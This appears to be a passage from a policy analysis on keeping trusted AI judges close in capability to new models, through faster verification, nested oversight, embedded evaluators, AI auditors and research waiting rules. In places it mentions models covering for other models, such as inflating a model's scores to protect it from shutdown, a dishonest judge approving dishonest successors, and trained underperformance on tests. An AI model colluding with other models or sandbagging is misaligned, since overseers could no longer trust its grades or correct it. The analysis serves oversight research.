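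| Scenario | Gap with six months of verification | Gap with three months of verification | Longest verification time for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 points | 4 points | 7.7 months |
| Current | 14 points | 7 points | 4.2 months |
| Fast | 29 points | 16 points | 1.9 months |

In the fast scenario, a developer that halved its verification time from six months to three would still have a slightly larger gap at the end of 2027 than it has now. The scenario may also understate growth, which could rise well above 67.4 points a year if a superhuman AI researcher arrives early in 2027. Nobody has data from which to estimate the gap in that case.

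Past growth rates support the current scenario best, at least for Anthropic and for the next few months. The evidence for the fast scenario is mostly indirect, since that scenario depends on whether AI's contribution to research keeps compounding. But a developer choosing how much to invest in verification would be unwise to ignore it. If the developer prepares for fast growth and growth stays at the current rate, it will have spent too much on testing. If it plans for the current rate and aims for a 10-point gap, it will allow 4.2 months for verification, and in the fast scenario its judges will be 21 points behind by December 2027.

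If a developer relies on inability alone and trusts no new model during the year, its gap grows by 15.5 points in the slow scenario, 29 in the current one and 48 in the fast one.

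## Ways to keep the lag from growing

When a developer verifies its models in parallel, the capability gap between its newest trusted judge and its newest policy is about *gV*, the growth rate times the verification time. Faster verification narrows the gap by reducing *V*, and rules that slow AI research narrow it by reducing *g*. A developer can also leave the gap as it is and cross it in several steps, using models of intermediate strength as judges. Retraining an old judge on newer answers recovers some accuracy but doesn't make the judge much more capable.

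### Smaller steps

In nested oversight, a trusted judge checks a model that is only somewhat stronger. If that model passes, it becomes the next trusted judge and checks a stronger one, until some judge is close enough in strength to the newest policy to grade it. Engels and colleagues use the Elo ratings from their oversight games to calculate the chance that such a chain succeeds. Every link has to work, so they multiply together the chances of success for each link.

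Suppose the newest policy is *Δ* points of general ability ahead of the first judge, and the developer divides this distance into *n* equal links. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds *m* points of skill at the game, for judges and policies alike. In every link, the policy then leads its judge by *D*₀ + *mΔ*/*n* rating points, where *D*₀ is again the policy's lead over a judge of equal general ability. The whole chain works with probability

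[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*₀ + *mΔ*/*n*)/400))]^*n*

For example, suppose *Δ* is 400, *m* is 1 and *D*₀ is −400. The first judge and the newest policy then have equal ratings at the game (a "domain gap" of 0), so checking the policy in a single step succeeds half the time.

| Links | Policy's lead in each link | Chance that one link works | Chance that the chain works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
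| 2 | −200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | −267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | −300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | −360 | 89% | 31% |

Extra links make each check easier but add chances to fail. Two links are best in this example, and ten are much worse than a single check.

The chain helps only because judging is easier than evading the judge when both models are equally capable. If this advantage, *D*₀, were 0, a single link would work 9% of the time and a chain of two links 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one link is always best when *D*₀ is 0. When *D*₀ is very large, the best number of links approaches *Δ* ln(10)/400, or about one link for every 174 points.

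They also applied the method to the curves they had fitted to their four games, using the best number of links for each. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than guessing, and all four are extrapolations beyond the range of models tested.

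The estimates assume that every policy is trying to beat its judge. If most models are honest, a developer is much less likely to end up with a dishonest judge than these figures suggest. The calculation also treats the links as independent, but Engels and colleagues measured only single links. Real links could depend on one another, which could make errors worse or better. For example, a dishonest model that became a judge could deliberately approve dishonest successors, and the later links would then provide no protection.

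A developer must also keep extending the chain as new policies arrive. Suppose the developer adds a link every three months and each one has a 95% chance of working. The chance that every link has worked falls to one half after about 13.5 links, or three years and four months. If models improved twice as fast and each link still covered the same amount of improvement, the chance would fall to one half in about 20 months.

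Each link costs one verification time, and the links can't run in parallel because each one needs the judge from the link before. If a link can safely span *s* points and takes *V* years, the chain advances by *s*/*V* points a year. It keeps up with the newest policies only if

*V* ≤ *s*/*g*

If each link spans 10 points, the time limits are the same as for keeping the gap within 10 points: 7.7 months at the old growth rate, 4.2 months at 28.8 points a year and 1.8 months at 67.4. Each link is safer if it is shorter, but halving its length also halves the time available for it.

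The evidence is mixed on whether testing is fast enough. According to miclchen, METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks, which would be fast enough at all three growth rates. The rough estimate of *V* from METR's reviews, four to five and a half months, is fast enough at the old rate but borderline or too slow at 28.8 points a year. At that rate, the newest policy would move ahead by another 38 points during the 16 months needed for a chain of four links at four months each. Nested oversight therefore depends on fast verification and can't replace it.

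### Evaluators inside the company

About half of the four months in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed before the review began. The estimate allows a month between the end of training and release, and METR started about a month after release. The review took nine weeks. If METR had started on the day training ended and worked at the same speed, *V* would have been about two months. At 28.8 points a year, the gap would have been 5 points instead of 10.

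Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company and have some of its employees' access, could make such an early start possible. They don't have to negotiate access for every model, and they can prepare tests during training on intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late. It cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, as a problem that arose much earlier in development.

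Before these programmes began, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that an unreleased model could cause harm through a company's internal use, and that thieves could steal a powerful one. It called for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities and for better forecasts before training begins.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

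Apollo Research's part comes closest to what a developer would need to know about a judge. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to do this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A judge that deliberately misgraded its successor would be an example.

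Other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work assessing how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The work could make later verification faster and more reliable, but it won't establish that any particular model is trustworthy.

The main objection is that access may be too limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the planned investigations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits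 of its work publicly, so readers should at least be able to tell what it could not examine.

Nobody has yet shown that embedded evaluators reduce *V*. Some evidence takes time to appear, however good an evaluator's access is. METR relied on evidence from public use when it reviewed Opus 4.6. If it had finished the review within two months of the end of training, it would have had less of that evidence, and its conclusion might have been weaker.

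### AI auditors

Developers can also use AI to do more of the checking, as Anthropic already does in its behavioural audits. AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help outside auditors and sometimes conduct audits themselves. For example, they could review all of a company's AI research for signs that the company had trained a model to underperform on capability tests. It would be easier to let an AI auditor read confidential material because the company can shut it down and erase its memory afterwards.

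Automation speeds up only part of verification. Suppose verification takes four months, and AI could take over three months of that work. If AI did its part ten times as fast, *V* would fall to 1.3 months. Even if AI did its part instantly, one month would remain, and at 67.4 points a year, that month would still mean a gap of nearly 6 points.

A developer also needs a reason to trust the auditor. If the developer uses an already trusted model, the audit adds another layer of nested oversight, and the auditor may be too weak to understand the new model's behaviour. If the developer uses the newest model, the auditor is the same kind of model as the one it is checking. This is a concern because of the experiments in which models inflated another model's scores to protect it from shutdown.

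The problem is less severe when the auditor produces evidence that others can check. An untrusted model could search millions of transcripts for sabotage and pass on the suspicious ones, with the relevant passages marked. People or a trusted judge could then confirm each case without relying on the auditor's opinion. They couldn't confirm a report of no sabotage, because a dishonest auditor could leave out the sabotage it found.

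The developer could test for such omissions with planted cases, as in narrow validation, though a dishonest auditor might recognise them. Using auditors from several companies helps if their failures are independent. If three auditors each miss 20% of the sabotage independently, all three miss only 0.8% of it. If they tend to miss the same sabotage, or all protect other models, all three could miss as much as 20%.

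In a takeoff, the lag limits how much automation can speed up verification, because the newest models would do the research while older ones did the audits that had to be trustworthy. The developer could use newer models to search for problems, but if those models found none, it would still have to rely on trusted auditors or people to be confident in that result.

### Slowing the research instead

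Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Some proposals would slow that growth by restricting which models companies can use for research.

AI Futures Project tentatively proposes a rule that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. This would delay the point at which models could sabotage research or shape their successors to share their own goals. To enforce the rule, auditors would need to see what a company's models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Ideally, AI Futures Project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

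annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a shorter wait with a fixed start. The developer files a fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor, and for a set number of days it can use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models, such as those that appear in long tasks or in large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

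The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang decided against blocking this, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Frequent checkpoints would also suit nested oversight, which needs models of intermediate strength.

As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The commitment accompanied Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws that would include such speed limits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators.

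Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

Longer waits may delay superintelligence less than expected. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. The estimated delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

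### When a waiting rule helps judges

None of these rules makes verification faster, so the newest trusted judge still lags the new policies the developer trains by *V* months. The capability gap narrows only if a rule slows how fast new policies improve.

A waiting rule therefore barely helps judges if AI assistance contributes little to growth. It helps most when better models are speeding up research, as in the fast scenario. The table gives a rough calculation for that scenario, assuming that each rule starts in December 2026, the rise in growth comes entirely from better research models, and verification takes six months.

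| Wait before a model can do research | Growth in December 2027 | Gap between judge and policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 points a year | 29 points |
| 14 days | 65 points a year | 28 points |
| 60 days | 57 points a year | 24 points |
| 90 days | 53 points a year | 23 points |
| Nine months | 37 points a year | 15 points |

Under the nine-month rule, companies could do research only with models that exist today and growth would not rise above its current rate until September 2027. The calculation leaves out any immediate fall in growth when companies go back to older research models, so it may understate the effect of long waits. It may also overstate the effect, since people and computing power contribute to growth too.

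The result is different for a judge that monitors AI researchers, because the rule also makes the monitored models older. If verification takes six months and research models must be at least nine months old, the developer can verify every model before it starts doing research. The newest trusted judge could then be three months newer than the newest model it monitors. But with only a 14-day wait and four months of verification, a new model would work as a researcher for about three and a half months before the developer could trust it as a judge.

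A long wait could also worsen the judges used in training. A judge that supplies rewards for a new policy is arguably assisting AI research, so under a nine-month rule without an exemption, the developer would have to use a judge at least nine months old, even if it could verify one in six months. Capability growth would then have to slow by more than a third for the gap between judge and policy to be smaller than it would be with a six-month lag.

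That may be too much to expect at the current growth rate. If the rule removed the 80% of the recent acceleration that METR attributed to AI, growth would fall 37%, from 28.8 to about 18 points a year. A nine-month-old judge would then trail by just under 14 points, compared with just over 14 for a six-month-old judge without the rule. Older research models would still provide some help, so the rule would probably widen the gap. Exempting trusted judges would avoid this, but auditors would have to prevent companies from using the exemption for other training work.

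AI Futures Project also proposes slowing growth by limiting computing power. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for improving capabilities. Such limits would not restrict which judges a company could use. But AI Futures Project expects the nine-month rule to allow faster progress than these limits at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where it thinks extra time is most valuable.

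### Why delaying only public release may not help

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that keeping a model from the public while a company's own staff continue to use it may leave the most important risk in place. If AI takes over AI research, a misaligned model used inside the company could pass its goals on to its successors. By the time a dangerous successor was ready for release, preventing a catastrophe might be much harder. The successor might also appear safe in tests, and competition would create strong pressure to release it.

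Delay also prevents outside safety researchers from studying the model and gives the public less time to understand what AI can do and prepare for it. For trusted judging, it also means that nobody can gather evidence from public use, so any verification that relies on such evidence takes longer.

The post acknowledges reasons to delay public release. Keeping a model private probably reduces the short-term risk that people will use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. It also prevents competitors from using the model to speed up their research, or from training their models on its outputs. The post describes this speed-up as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but tentatively concludes that the benefits are greater. It recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use.

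Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. If the pause lasts longer than the 14-day research wait, Anthropic will be able to use a new model to improve its successors before the public can use it.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on the company's capability index between late February and late September 2026. That is about two months of progress at 28.8 points a year. The rule would give companies a reason to release models sooner, which would help outside researchers who need newer judges, but it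 could also encourage companies to release models that people could misuse. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow AI progress enough on its own.

### Comparing the remedies under slow and fast growth

The table compares the gaps in December 2027 in the slow and fast scenarios. The nine-month rule includes an exemption for judges.

| Remedy | Gap under slow growth | Gap under fast growth |
|---|---|---|
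| None (six months of verification) | 8 points | 29 points |
| 90-day wait before research use | 8 points | 23 points |
| Nine-month rule | 8 points | 15 points |
| Verification in two months | 3 points | 11 points |
| Verification in two months and nine-month rule | 3 points | 6 points |

Faster verification helps in both scenarios, and a developer can pursue it without waiting for competitors or governments. The waiting rules matter only when AI is speeding up research. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that a takeoff will happen should expect the rules to be little burden. But if a takeoff happens, a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, which is one reason to apply the rules to every company.

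Slower growth would also help nested oversight. With 10-point links, the limit on verification time is 1.9 months by the end of the fast scenario, so even two-month verification would be slightly too slow. The nine-month rule would raise that limit to about 3.7 months.

The two-month figure is the least certain part of this comparison. It is based on a single review, with the delays before it removed, and that review was not meant to establish whether the model would be an honest judge.
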